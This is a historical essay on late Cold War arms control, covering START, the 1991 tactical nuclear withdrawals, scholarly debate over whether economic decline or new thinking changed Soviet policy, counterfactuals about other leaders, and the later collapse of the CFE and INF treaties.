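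Three technical disputes then remained: how to count a missile after removing some of its warheads, what made a missile a new type, and how much test data a country could hide. Scowcroft advised Bush on 6 June 1991 that insisting on every American position would be "almost certainly self-defeating". Bush wrote to Gorbachev and moved towards his position on new types and test data. On 4 July Nazarkin and Linton Brooks, Burt's successor, spoke privately at a reception in Geneva and agreed that only the two top military commanders could settle the rest. Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, met General Colin Powell in Washington within days, and the presidents signed START on 31 July.

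Bush's caution probably delayed START, especially in 1989, when the review left most American positions unchanged. But the claim that it wasted two years doesn't account for Baklanov's opposition and the CFE dispute, which were Soviet problems. Change in Moscow seems to have been necessary for START but not sufficient. Gorbachev made most of the concessions, but he still needed an American president who wanted the treaty enough to overrule his own officials.

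### The August coup and the tactical withdrawals

Neither START nor the INF Treaty covered tactical nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells, short-range missiles and bombs meant for the battlefield. On 19 August 1991 a group that included Baklanov tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup failed within three days, but it weakened the central government while thousands of these tactical weapons were in republics moving towards independence.

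On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty. According to von Hippel, he acted out of concern for the security of the Soviet weapons and removed more than 3,000 American ones from allied countries. He also took tactical nuclear weapons off navy ships, including the cruise missiles that his negotiators had fought to keep out of START. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* (2016), Susan Koch, a member of Bush's staff, says that a very small group prepared the plan in three weeks. Gorbachev announced matching withdrawals on 5 October. In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2018), Koch writes that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, though that period began before the withdrawals.

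Fear had the opposite effect in 1983, when the Soviet Union left the missile talks less than two weeks after Able Archer, partly because each government then feared the other. In 1991 Washington feared that Moscow would lose control of its weapons, which Gorbachev had as much reason to prevent as Bush did. Trust made it easier to act on that shared interest. Bush telephoned Gorbachev before his speech, and Gorbachev was cautious but let Bush say publicly that he was optimistic about the Soviet response. Two years earlier the Americans had wanted to detect almost any cheating on START, but in 1991 Bush asked for no inspections before he began.

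Besides trust, the military situation had changed. Soviet troops were leaving Eastern Europe, so many of the short-range American weapons could now hit only countries that Washington wanted to help. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* notes that some of Bush's senior officials already saw little value in tactical nuclear weapons, and the National Security Archive (2016) traces Bush's initiatives to proposals that Gorbachev had made years before. The coup had also discredited the Soviet hardliners who might have resisted. The coup therefore looks like a real trigger that led both governments to quickly take steps they already saw as sensible and requiring little sacrifice.

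The drawback of moving quickly without a treaty was that the United States had no right to count the tactical warheads that Gorbachev kept for his navy, air force and air defences. Von Hippel puts their number at about 3,500.

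## Whether ideas or material decline changed Soviet policy

Most of the concessions behind the three treaties came from Moscow, so explaining the treaties requires explaining why Soviet policy changed. Gorbachev's aides attributed the change to new thinking. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that economic decline largely explains both the new ideas and the new policy. If decline changed both the leaders' ideas and their decisions, the ideas add little to the explanation, a problem social scientists call endogeneity.

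### The argument from decline

Brooks and Wohlforth first try to show that the decline was steep and that Soviet leaders could see it. Besides slowing growth, they cite falling life expectancy, more young men avoiding the draft, and a drop of almost 11 per cent in foreign patents granted to Soviet scientists between 1981 and 1985. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers, while the United States made nearly 8.7 million.

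The Soviet Union's international position made its relative decline worse. Before the First World War, British leaders panicked when their economy grew 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly than Germany's, but Britain could hope that its rivals would compete with one another. The Soviet Union had one main rival, so any relative loss was an American gain. It was also a challenger whose economy had never come close to matching America's. Unlike a leading power, which can decline for decades and still be first, a challenger that stops catching up eventually has to give up the challenge.

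Decline alone does not determine a government's policy. Wohlforth (2000), in *Ideology and the Cold War*, writes that a declining state can lash out through war or intimidation, hold fast, or retrench and appease the stronger side while rebuilding at home. Lashing out made little sense against a stronger coalition with nuclear weapons. Holding fast was becoming more expensive, partly because Moscow was subsidising Eastern European allies whose goods were falling further behind world standards.

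Brooks and Wohlforth identify a material pressure on Soviet policy that earlier scholars had mostly overlooked. From the late 1970s, Western companies increasingly formed alliances to share the expense and risk of new technology, and spread their production across countries. They did this most in industries that also supply the military, such as computers, electronics and aerospace. Soviet factories were cut off from these networks, and the West would not relax its trade restrictions unless Soviet foreign policy became more moderate. Soviet leaders who wanted Western technology therefore had a reason to retrench even if they cared only about military power.

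Finally, Brooks and Wohlforth ask how officials who rejected new thinking responded to Gorbachev's policies. If ideas rather than material decline had changed Soviet policy, these "old thinkers" should have judged the country's position differently and proposed another strategy. They find that most old thinkers accepted Gorbachev's description of the crisis and did little to stop the general change of course.

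They count only economic costs as material pressure. They mention nuclear weapons briefly, as a margin of safety that made retrenchment easier for many officials to accept. This is almost the opposite of crisis fear, since it implies that Soviet leaders could give up some weapons partly because the remaining ones still protected them.

### What the conservatives said

The best evidence that material decline changed Soviet policy comes from men who later turned against Gorbachev. Dmitri Yazov, his defence minister from 1987, joined the August 1991 coup. In a 1999 interview he said that the Soviet Union "simply lacked the power to oppose" the prosperous states of NATO and had to find an alternative to the arms race. Valery Boldin, Gorbachev's chief of staff and another plotter, blamed the country's technological lag partly on its isolation from world markets.

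Marshal Akhromeyev and Georgii Kornienko wrote in their memoir that the economic possibilities for military confrontation "had been exhausted" by the mid-1980s. According to Shultz's memoirs, which Brooks and Wohlforth quote, Akhromeyev told him at the Washington summit in December 1987 that the Soviet Union was in trouble and "that is why we made such a lopsided deal on INF." Akhromeyev had good reason to tell an American official that Moscow wanted to get along, but it would be odd for a chief of the General Staff to invent this explanation.

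Igor Belousov, who headed the Military-Industrial Commission from 1988, told a session of the Big Five that "we need START like we need bread and water". He thought the country could accept a two-to-one disadvantage, or worse. His remark is probably the best evidence here, because he made it to colleagues while they were deciding what to concede, and the diplomat Yuri Nazarkin wrote it down.

Brooks and Wohlforth point out that conservatives who blamed Gorbachev for the Soviet collapse had every incentive to claim that the country could have kept competing, which makes their admissions of decline more convincing. *Reagan, Bush, and Gorbachev* notes, however, that two of these conservatives, General Valentin Varennikov and Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB chief who helped organise the August 1991 coup, insisted that the United States had subverted and destroyed the Soviet Union. This does not quite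 contradict Brooks and Wohlforth, who are explaining the change in foreign policy, not the breakup of the country, and who also cite Kryuchkov's admission that Soviet technology lagged seriously behind.

### English's reply

In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, English (2002) accused Brooks and Wohlforth of favoring material causes over the influence of the new thinkers. He accepted that the Soviet Union was badly overextended and that economic decline was necessary for reform, but he objected that they had not shown decline to be sufficient.

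English argued partly from the origins of the new thinkers, which he had traced in his earlier book to the period after Stalin. A review in America's *Rethinking New Thinking* (2001) found that he had convincingly refuted the view that Soviet society stopped rethinking its future when the thaw ended in the mid-1960s. If many of the ideas were already circulating by then, the sharp slowdown of the mid-1970s cannot have created them. English also argued that Western military and economic power had little to do with many of these thinkers' intellectual development.

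In their rejoinder, *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) partly concede the point. They admit that they should have separated the origins of the ideas from their adoption as policy, and say that they meant to explain only the adoption. They also quote English's book, in which the new thinkers stress Soviet weakness and want to learn from Western technology. The concession leaves decline as the reason an existing doctrine won support in the Politburo, but the content of that doctrine still depended on what the new thinkers had been developing.

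English also argued that hard-liners had another option. He cited an interview with General Makhmut Gareev, a former deputy to Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, Akhromeyev's predecessor as chief of the General Staff. Gareev said he and Ogarkov had wanted to abandon costly clients in the Third World, stay out of Afghanistan and stop matching the American arsenal weapon for weapon.

Brooks and Wohlforth read the same interview and found that Gareev had also wanted smaller armed forces, fewer troops in Eastern Europe and an end to building aircraft carriers. They see this as a hard-liner's version of retrenchment, larger than anything Gorbachev did before 1988. Gareev also called for a crash programme in military electronics on the scale of the Soviet effort to build thermonuclear weapons and missiles in the 1950s. Brooks and Wohlforth doubt that the economy could have supported it, since by Gorbachev's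 figures the military already took 80 per cent of spending on science.

They are right that Gareev wanted to retrench, but his plan was to keep competing with the United States at lower cost. Neither side lists an arms treaty among his proposals, let alone one that required Moscow to give up more than Washington. If the Soviet Union had followed his advice, it might have cut its army without destroying its SS-20 missiles.

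The two sides also disputed Yazov's testimony. English suspected that Yazov had gone along with Gorbachev to protect his career, and relied on a biography by General Leonid Ivashov, Yazov's friend and fellow officer. Brooks and Wohlforth found evidence for their view in the same book. After he became minister, Yazov had the Institute of Military History study Russian military reforms since the sixteenth century. He was most impressed by the troop cuts that followed Russia's defeat in the Crimean War, which were part of a plan to modernise the country. He later used economic arguments to persuade his fellow officers to accept Gorbachev's reductions.

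This makes careerism a less likely explanation of Yazov's views, but it does not show that he was a typical old thinker. Gorbachev had chosen him to replace Sokolov, who opposed the SS-23 concession. By 1988 Gorbachev had selected some of the conservatives who ran the ministries, so their agreement is weaker evidence of what other officials would have done.

### Probability and the missing alternative

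Brooks and Wohlforth object that they never claimed decline left Moscow no choice, as English's criticism assumes, but only that decline made retrenchment the most likely response. They criticise English for not saying how likely the alternatives were, though they give no figure themselves.

Both sides may be right, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose decline raises the chance of some kind of retrenchment from 20 to 80 per cent under any leader. Suppose also that, if the Soviet Union retrenches, the chance that it accepts terms like those of the INF Treaty is 75 per cent under Gorbachev and 15 per cent under a more conservative leader.

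| | Gorbachev | More conservative leader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With decline | 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% | 0.8 × 0.15 = 12% |
| Without decline | 0.2 × 0.75 = 15% | 0.2 × 0.15 = 3% |

In this example, decline makes the treaty four times as likely and having Gorbachev in office makes it five times as likely. Retrenchment is the most likely response under both leaders, as Brooks and Wohlforth argue, but the treaty is likely only under Gorbachev.

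Brooks and Wohlforth's failure to find a written alternative to retrenchment is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a leader needs a plan to start a new policy but not to continue the old one. English described much of the Brezhnev-era leadership as content to muddle through indefinitely. Brooks and Wohlforth themselves write that Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko clung to the status quo while trying to contain its costs. In 1982 Brezhnev told his commanders to restrain defence spending, and his Politburo had already ruled out sending troops into Poland. The Soviet Union continued this approach for about five years, and it is not clear why it could not have done so for five more.

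### Brown and Evangelista

Archie Brown rejects the idea that Moscow had no alternative. He said in History News Network's *Interview With Historian Archie Brown* that dissatisfaction with this widespread assumption led him to write a book on the end of the Cold War. *Perestroika và sự kết thúc Chiến tranh Lạnh* (Brown, 2007), a Vietnamese translation of his article based on Politburo records and Soviet memoirs, gives the main credit to three interdependent factors: a new leadership, new ideas and the long-established power of Soviet institutions. Brown accepts that Reagan was important in some respects.

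A common objection to explanations from ideas is that reformist intellectuals had existed for decades without changing much. The answer is that they needed a General Secretary who agreed with them and whose office gave him the authority to overrule people who did not. The handling of the SS-23 fits this account well. In *Mikhail Gorbachev*, Brown (2021) reserves the word "transformational" for a leader who plays a decisive role in introducing systemic change. A leader can meet that standard and still be responding to economic decline, so the label does not settle the dispute with Brooks and Wohlforth.

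Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) argues that some of the ideas came from abroad, through contacts between Soviet and Western scientists. His best evidence is the Soviet test moratorium of 1985 and the American seismic stations that Velikhov arranged in Kazakhstan. Economic strain explains these poorly, because both came well before Gorbachev's economic programme failed, and pausing nuclear tests did little to reduce military spending. The scientists supplied specific proposals that a leader worried only about money would have had little reason to choose.

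Evangelista does not claim that ideas alone were enough. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, he agrees that the growing shortage of resources helped to weaken opposition to reform, though he doubts that the military supported reform at the start. He also doubts Akhromeyev's later claim to have been one of its initiators. The scientists' influence was probably greatest on nuclear testing and inspection, where they had expertise that Gorbachev's civilian advisers lacked. Their influence is harder to see in the decision to give up the SS-20s, for which the best documents are by Yakovlev.

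### Did the same decline lead to different choices?

The new ideas probably made little difference if people who saw the same decline wanted the same policy. If those people wanted different policies, decline cannot be the whole explanation. The table applies this test to seven officials.

| Official | View of the Soviet position | Choices on arms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gorbachev | The country would lose another round of the arms race | Gave up the package and the SS-23; cut troops unilaterally |
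| Ligachev | The economy could not "breathe" under the military budget | Wanted greater INF concessions in 1986; later criticised the treaty |
| Akhromeyev | The economy could not support continued confrontation | Accepted the main INF bargain; opposed giving up the SS-23 and unilateral troop cuts |
| Yazov | The country lacked the power to oppose NATO | Supported and carried out the troop cuts |
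| Belousov | The economy was at a dead end | Wanted START even on unequal terms |
| Baklanov | The defence burden was bearable | Questioned whether the country needed START |
| Gareev | The technological gap was growing | Wanted smaller forces and a crash programme in military electronics |

The officials agreed to a striking degree on the general need to reduce military commitments. The main exception was Baklanov, who told Gorbachev that defence took less than 12 per cent of output, though he later conceded that it might have been 15. Few colleagues found his case credible. The officials' agreement is good support for Brooks and Wohlforth.

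Soviet officials agreed much less about the treaties than about the economy. Baklanov and Belousov both represented the arms industry, and neither was a new thinker, but they took opposite positions on START. Gorbachev's doctrine cannot explain their disagreement, but the disagreement shows that decline left room for choice. Akhromeyev shared Gorbachev's view of the economy and still opposed two of his most important concessions.

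Ligachev's position is harder to determine. Brooks and Wohlforth cite a document from October 1986 in which he and the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, argue for greater concessions on intermediate-range missiles. This suggests that conservatives might have accepted an INF treaty for their own reasons. But Snyder (1988), writing while Ligachev was the second most powerful man in the Politburo, described his views on détente as having an almost "Brezhnevian cast" and thought he might produce a scaled-down version of Gorbachev's programme. William Odom likewise judged that Ligachev wanted reform without losing the country's international military status. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that critics without final responsibility could ask for both lower spending and undiminished power. That is fair, but it also means nobody knows which of the two Ligachev would have given up if he had been in charge.

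The test works better for people who did have final responsibility. Andropov and Chernenko knew the country was declining and refused the zero option, which Gorbachev accepted. Brooks and Wohlforth can answer that each year of stagnation made it clearer that the problem was permanent. Yet by the figures they use, output grew by 4.1 per cent in 1986, thanks to a good harvest, and Gorbachev made his INF offer in February 1987. The country had a new leader by then, but its economy had not suddenly become worse since Chernenko's death.

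Brooks and Wohlforth might accept much of this. They write that explaining why Moscow gave up the SS-23 differs from explaining why it chose retrenchment, and that ideas may prove important in such finer decisions. Many of the most important questions about the treaties concern details like that missile, even if a historian of grand strategy can reasonably treat them as minor. The argument from decline explains the treaties less well than it explains the general retreat.

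More documents would help, though Kramer, in *Ideology and the Cold War*, doubts that even complete access to the archives would prove either side entirely right. The most useful find would be a General Staff or party proposal from 1985 to 1987 for a slower retreat, with smaller forces but no unequal treaties. If many officials had supported such a proposal, Gorbachev's beliefs would explain more of the change in policy. Evidence that conservatives pressed for quick agreements before he did would make Brooks and Wohlforth's case much stronger.

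### What American leaders noticed

Soviet concessions could also lead to treaties by changing how American leaders saw the Soviet Union. Haas (2007), in *The United States and the End of the Cold War*, asked what persuaded the most important officials under Reagan and Bush that the Soviet threat was fading. He compared when their assessments changed with when Soviet power, foreign policy, and domestic ideology and institutions changed. If American leaders cared mainly about power, for example, their fears should have eased as the Soviet Union weakened.

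Haas found that American leaders' beliefs followed Soviet domestic change most closely. They concluded that the Cold War was ending once they believed that Gorbachev was committed to core liberal values and that liberal institutions were likely to protect those values. He thinks this also explains why American leaders mainly tried to reassure Moscow as the Cold War ended instead of using their greater power to coerce it.

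His finding fits Ambassador Matlock's recollection that the reform proposals published in May 1988 convinced Matlock. It also fits Bush's 1989 directive, which made democracy and a market economy conditions for better relations. It counts against Kydd's account, in which the troop cuts of December 1988 should have been more persuasive than reforms at home. But the dates don't clearly separate the effects of domestic reform from those of personal diplomacy. The proposals that impressed Matlock appeared just before Reagan's visit to Moscow, so both could have changed American minds in the same week.

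Keren Yarhi-Milo's work centers on personal diplomacy. Her book *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) studies how leaders and intelligence agencies judge an adversary's intentions. Her "selective attention thesis" holds that the two groups notice different things. She argues that political leaders sometimes ignore costly signals and focus more on less costly information that is vivid, meaning personal and emotionally involving. She told Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* (2016) that intelligence analysts concentrate on factors such as military capability.

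*In the Eye of the Beholder* tests the selective attention thesis on some 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. Its three cases are American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and during Reagan's, and British views of Nazi Germany. The evidence strongly supported the thesis and gave mixed support to two rival explanations, that observers judge an adversary's intentions by its actions or by its military capabilities.

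Bush came back from two days of talks with Gorbachev at Malta committed to arms control, although the Soviet troop cuts a year earlier had not stopped him from pausing the START talks. This is consistent with the idea that meeting Gorbachev persuaded him, but the Berlin Wall had also opened in the meantime, so the meeting may not fully explain the change. Haas and Yarhi-Milo could both be right if domestic reform persuaded leaders mainly when they heard about it from Gorbachev himself.

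### Reform and the treaties by date

American leaders did not need to see liberal reform before signing a treaty. They signed the INF Treaty in 1987, more than a year before Soviet citizens first voted in competitive national elections under Gorbachev, in March 1989.

| Date | Change inside the Soviet Union | Arms decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1985–86 | Gorbachev promotes Shevardnadze, Yakovlev and Chernyaev | Test moratorium; plan to abolish nuclear weapons |
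| 1987 | Foreign investment becomes legal for the first time since the 1920s | Separate INF offer in February; INF Treaty in December |
| Mid-1988 | A party conference discusses political reform | INF Treaty enters into force |
| December 1988 | Foreigners may own a majority share of joint ventures | Unilateral troop cuts |
| March 1989 | Competitive elections | CFE talks open in Vienna |
| November 1990 | The elected parliament has been sitting for 18 months | CFE Treaty |
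| July 1991 | The central government is losing control of the republics | START |

In 1987 the Communist Party still ran a one-party state, and the General Secretary could make a major concession without telling most of the Politburo. But the party's leaders and their aims had changed. The CFE Treaty and START came after the elections, so political reform may have made Washington more willing to complete them. But START moved slowly even as the Soviet Union became more democratic.

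The reforms came too late to explain why the United States accepted the INF Treaty. The proposals that convinced Matlock appeared only on the day the Senate approved the treaty.

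## Arms control under other leaders

The claim that the treaties required Gorbachev implies that another leader in his place would not have signed them. This is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if the past had been different. Many historians distrust counterfactuals but use them anyway. The political scientist Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, gives the example of E. H. Carr, who dismissed them but argued that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that socialism would have developed differently without Stalin.

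### How to change the past carefully

Lebow argues that a counterfactual should change as little as possible, because the more it alters leaders' goals and circumstances, the harder their behaviour is to predict. Illness, accidents and assassinations make good starting points, since they often have nothing to do with politics. The change must also not have other effects that would prevent the imagined outcome. For example, if Richard Nixon had won the 1960 election, he might have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. But he would probably also have sent American forces to support the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and if they had overthrown Fidel Castro, there would have been no missiles to bomb.

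Uncertainty grows with each step. If five steps each have an even chance, the final result follows only about 3 per cent of the time. Another political scientist, James Fearon, would therefore allow only causes that are close in time to their supposed effects. Lebow thinks this would rule out some of the most important uses of counterfactuals. He instead asks historians to say whether they are predicting one exact outcome or any of several similar ones. For the INF Treaty, this means distinguishing the terms of 1987 from any agreement that limited the same missiles.

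George Breslauer, a specialist on Soviet leadership, and Lebow applied this approach in a chapter of *Ending the Cold War* (2004), which Lebow edited with Richard Herrmann. They looked for people other than Gorbachev, Reagan and Bush who might have come to power, and worked out how the two governments would then have dealt with each other. Lebow describes the method as inferring each candidate's policies from his career, his earlier commitments and the country's situation in 1985. Breslauer and Lebow found that different strategies by either superpower or its allies could have sped up, slowed down, altered or derailed the process that ended the Cold War.

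That conclusion is so broad that almost any result would fit it, and it does not distinguish between the treaties. In *Mikhail S. Gorbachev*, Breslauer also calls Gorbachev "one of my political heroes", so he may have been inclined to find him hard to replace.

The wording of a question can also affect the answer. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and when every more violent outcome became impossible. These are logically the same question, but when the experts considered the violent outcomes, they thought the result had been much more open. Historians who study alternatives may therefore exaggerate how easily events could have gone differently, while those who start from the actual outcome may underestimate it.

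### What the Politburo wanted in 1983

A draft record of the Politburo (1983) session of 31 May contains the views of several men who might have led the country instead of Gorbachev. They met about six months before the first Pershing IIs arrived in Europe. Andropov suggested combining the talks on intermediate-range missiles with those on strategic weapons, an idea he took from the former West German chancellor Willy Brandt. He also wanted to invite Britain and France. Gromyko expected them to refuse, but thought the proposal would "give us a break".

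Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, insisted on installing every missile already planned. He also suggested offering to cut nuclear weapons by half, including British and French ones. When the prime minister, Nikolai Tikhonov, objected that Britain and France would never agree, Ustinov replied that the world would still hear the proposal. Viktor Grishin, who ran the Moscow party organisation, supported Andropov and asked for more propaganda and a "short, but sharp document" from the Warsaw Pact. None of these men proposed accepting the zero option.

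Gorbachev was there too and also agreed with Andropov, calling for "a broad program of counter-measures". This is a serious problem for the method, because a historian who judged Gorbachev by what he said that day would have expected another conventional Soviet leader. Politburo members had good reason to agree with the General Secretary, so their words are weak evidence of what they would have done in his place. Grishin might also have surprised everyone, though nothing in the record suggests it.

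### The Soviet candidates

Andropov died in February 1984 after 15 months in office, so imagining him in better health requires only a small change to history. He was willing to limit some Soviet commitments, and at the same session he recalled telling the Cubans that the Soviet Union would not fight for them. According to Boston Review, he and Ustinov also authorised research from 1983 into cheap ways to counter SDI. Soviet designers narrowed 200 options to 30, which they expected to cost about 10 per cent as much as the American programme. With these options, Andropov might have worried less about SDI than Gorbachev did at Reykjavik.

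But Andropov had proposed combining the missile talks, and he would have had to abandon that idea to get a separate INF agreement. He might eventually have accepted equal limits above zero. For the armies in Europe, he suggested only reviving an offer of a non-aggression agreement between the two alliances. Gorbachev was Andropov's protégé, so if Andropov had lived longer, he might have delayed Gorbachev's rise rather than prevented it. The treaties could then have come several years later, under a different American president.

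Grishin and Grigory Romanov, the Central Committee secretary who oversaw the arms industry, were possible successors to Chernenko. Either would probably have continued the talks, because, as Zubok writes in Boston Review, nobody in the Politburo opposed them by 1985. Soviet officials disagreed about priorities. Some wanted to concentrate on strategic and medium-range missiles, where they thought agreement was most likely, while others wanted to deal with SDI first. Romanov was not at the 1983 session, and his views cannot be reliably inferred from his job, because Baklanov and Belousov, who both represented the arms industry, disagreed about START.

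Gromyko belonged to the group that put SDI first, so he would probably have kept the package longer than Gorbachev did. He formally proposed untying it in February 1987, but by then he was serving a General Secretary who wanted to do so. He was more flexible on troops than his reputation suggests. At the 1983 Politburo session he considered moving part of the Soviet army in Mongolia away from the Chinese border, but Ustinov objected that the country would lose a well-equipped position. Gorbachev therefore took an idea from Andropov's time further when he promised in December 1988 to bring most of the troops in Mongolia home. Gromyko died in July 1989, so even if he had become leader in 1985, somebody else would have had to finish START and the CFE Treaty.

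Yegor Ligachev is a less realistic candidate for general secretary in March 1985 because he did not join the Politburo until the following month. It would take a smaller change to history for him to have replaced Gorbachev in late 1986, after Reykjavik, if Gorbachev had fallen ill. Ligachev would then have inherited several concessions that Gorbachev had already offered the Americans.

The evidence that he would have signed an INF treaty is fairly good. In notes of the February 1987 meeting published by the National Security Archive, he said that if Moscow agreed to cut the medium-range missiles, "we will win right now" and its defence would be no weaker. A year later he joined Shevardnadze and Yazov in defending the treaty at televised hearings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Critics Scarce as Soviets Open INF 'Hearings'*. But he was supporting Gorbachev's policy on both occasions,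 so his argument for greater INF concessions in October 1986, when the Politburo was still committed to the package, is better evidence. He might still have refused to include the SS-23.

The table gives the most likely result under each leader, assuming that American policy stayed much the same.

| Soviet leader | INF missiles | Strategic weapons | Armies in Europe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Andropov, in better health | Perhaps equal limits above zero | Moderate cuts | A non-aggression agreement, with few cuts |
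| Grishin or Romanov | Long talks, perhaps with limits above zero | Moderate cuts | Some Soviet cuts to save money |
| Gromyko | No agreement until the two sides settle SDI | Slow progress, with a successor signing any treaty | Some withdrawals, mainly in Asia |
| Ligachev, from late 1986 | A treaty close to that of 1987, perhaps without the SS-23 | A treaty, probably with smaller cuts in heavy missiles | Large troop cuts; an unequal treaty less likely |

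### Other American presidents

On 30 March 1981 a gunman shot and badly wounded Reagan, who proposed the zero option eight months later. If Reagan had died, George H. W. Bush would have become president and might well have preferred Alexander Haig's plan for equal but smaller missile forces. Moscow could then have reached an agreement without giving up all its SS-20s, but Gorbachev would have had no American offer of zero to accept.

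SDI is also hard to imagine without Reagan. Without SDI, Moscow would have had no reason to add space weapons to the package, and the two governments could have avoided the main dispute at Reykjavik. They might have agreed on START sooner. However, Bush wanted to keep a large nuclear arsenal while the Soviet army was so strong, and might have offered smaller cuts.

Bush would also have had less protection from Republican critics. *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) ranks Reagan's political credibility at home above his ideological offensive abroad, and his emotional intelligence above his military build-up. This is convincing, but the Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, so it would still have passed if 27 of its supporters had voted against it. Some supporters might have hesitated without Reagan's backing, but a less trusted president could probably have won ratification if he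 was determined to.

If the Iran–Contra scandal had instead forced Reagan out, a successor who shared Margaret Thatcher's belief in nuclear deterrence could have delayed the INF Treaty by demanding cuts in the Soviet army first. Refusing the treaty outright would have been difficult, because Washington had defended the zero option for years. Gorbachev would probably still have announced troop cuts in December 1988 to support reform at home, and the INF Treaty might then have followed in 1989 or 1990. But START would have been harder to negotiate without experience of the INF inspections to build on. Bush and Gorbachev signed START only 19 days before the August 1991 coup, so even a short delay could have pushed the signing past it.

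Different foreign ministers might have been enough to change the result. Greenstein (1998), in *The Impact of Personality on the End of the Cold War*, includes them in his counterfactual analysis alongside Gorbachev and Reagan. Including them seems right for the INF Treaty, since Shultz and Shevardnadze did much to settle the question of shorter-range missiles in April 1987. If Gromyko had stayed on as foreign minister, Gorbachev would have had a more cautious adviser.

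### Would decline have forced any leader to disarm?

Brooks and Wohlforth, who think decline made retrenchment likely, say that incentives push people in a general direction "over the longer run". This is plausible, but it does little to explain treaties the Soviet Union signed in less than four years. Grishin or Romanov could have felt the same pressure and put off a decision until the mid-1990s.

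Poor states often keep arming. North Korea went through a famine in the 1990s and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Similarly, the Soviet Union took over Eastern Europe after the Second World War while only the United States had nuclear weapons, as an article on the website Rorotoko points out. By the mid-1980s each side could destroy the other, so it makes little sense to claim that military weakness forced Soviet leaders to end the Cold War.

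These examples show that poverty and military inferiority do not guarantee disarmament, but they are imperfect comparisons with the Soviet Union of 1985, which was trying to keep up with a richer rival while subsidising its allies. North Korea does not try to match the United States weapon for weapon, and the post-war Soviet economy was still growing quickly. For a leader in 1985 who wanted to save money without looking weak, the obvious solution was to keep the nuclear weapons and cut the army. Decline therefore makes large troop cuts likely under several leaders, but it does not make the destruction of the SS-20s likely.

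### Which treaties needed Gorbachev

Most of these leaders could have agreed to some limit on intermediate-range missiles, but probably only Gorbachev would have accepted the exact terms of 1987. Another leader would have had to stop counting British and French weapons, separate these missiles from the wider arms package, accept a limit of zero, admit inspectors and give up the SS-23. Gorbachev took the first of these steps before Reykjavik without consulting the military, according to Boston Review. A leader who wanted a treaty enough to take one step would have been more likely to take the next. If the first step had an even chance and each later one an 80 per cent chance, a leader would have taken all five about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent if every step had an even chance. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a similar treaty could be fairly likely while the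 actual one was not. Ligachev is the main exception, because he would have started with some of the steps already taken.

A strategic arms treaty looks the least dependent on Gorbachev. Brezhnev had negotiated with three American presidents in the 1970s, and Gromyko, Akhromeyev and the professional negotiators all wanted to continue. Halving the SS-18s is harder to imagine under another leader, because these missiles were among the most valued weapons in the Soviet arsenal. A more cautious leader would also have negotiated more slowly, but might have had more time, because without Gorbachev's political reforms the Soviet state would probably not have been collapsing in 1991. Any of several other leaders would therefore probably have signed some strategic treaty by the mid-1990s, though not one with all of START's terms.

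The CFE Treaty is the hardest to judge. Several leaders would probably have reduced the army, but the treaty's unequal terms also depended on the loss of Eastern Europe. Brooks and Wohlforth write that even Gorbachev would have been happy to keep the region if its citizens had not organised to overthrow their governments. But he did not use force when they did, and that was what mattered. Brezhnev's Politburo decided against sending troops into Poland in 1981, but the Polish government imposed martial law itself, so Moscow never had to choose between invading the country and losing it. Nobody can say with much confidence what Grishin, Romanov or Ligachev would have done if they had faced that choice in 1989.

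## What happened to the treaties after 1991

Gorbachev's successors had to decide whether to keep his treaties. If the treaties rested on political change in Moscow and trust between leaders, they should have weakened when Russia and the United States became rivals again. If they rested on a lasting fear of nuclear war, or a lasting interest in limiting each other's weapons, they should have survived. None of the three is still in force, and New START, the last successor to the 1991 treaty, expired in February 2026. Their end seems to favour the first explanation, but the political reversal was only one of several changes that made the treaties harder to keep.

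### How each treaty ended

The CFE Treaty set equal ceilings for NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but the Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, before the treaty came into force. Several of its former members later joined NATO. In 1999 the signatories agreed to replace the alliance ceilings with national ones, but NATO governments refused to ratify the change until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia complained that the Baltic states had joined NATO in 2004 without accepting any CFE limits. It suspended the treaty in December 2007 and stopped admitting inspectors. The United States and its allies kept sending Russia their data until 2011. Russia withdrew from the treaty on 7 November 2023, during its full-scale war in Ukraine, and the NATO members then suspended it as well.

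The INF Treaty allowed inspections for only 13 years, so they ended in 2001. When Washington publicly accused Moscow in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729, neither government still had the right under the treaty to inspect the other's missiles. Russia denied the charge, and the United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

Chekov argues that Russia's 9M729 missile was only the official reason for the US withdrawal from the INF treaty and that China was the main one. China had never signed the treaty and had built its missile force around the ranges forbidden to the United States and Russia. John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, said that Washington would reconsider only if Russia and China both eliminated such missiles. Chekov teaches at a Moscow university and treats the Russian violation as a mere allegation, so his ranking of the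 motives calls for some caution. But von Hippel, an American, also mentions both motives, writing that Russia tested a missile in the forbidden range and that the Trump administration was eager to match China's build-up. Washington probably used the Russian missile as legal grounds for leaving a treaty that it wanted to leave partly because of China.

Chekov writes that the loss of the SS-23 missile fed Russian criticism of the INF Treaty for decades, especially in the military and the arms industry. In 2019 Russia announced a moratorium on deploying missiles of the ranges the treaty had banned. By 2024 the United States was developing at least three such missiles and had taken launchers to exercises in Denmark and the Philippines. Russia abandoned its moratorium in August 2025.

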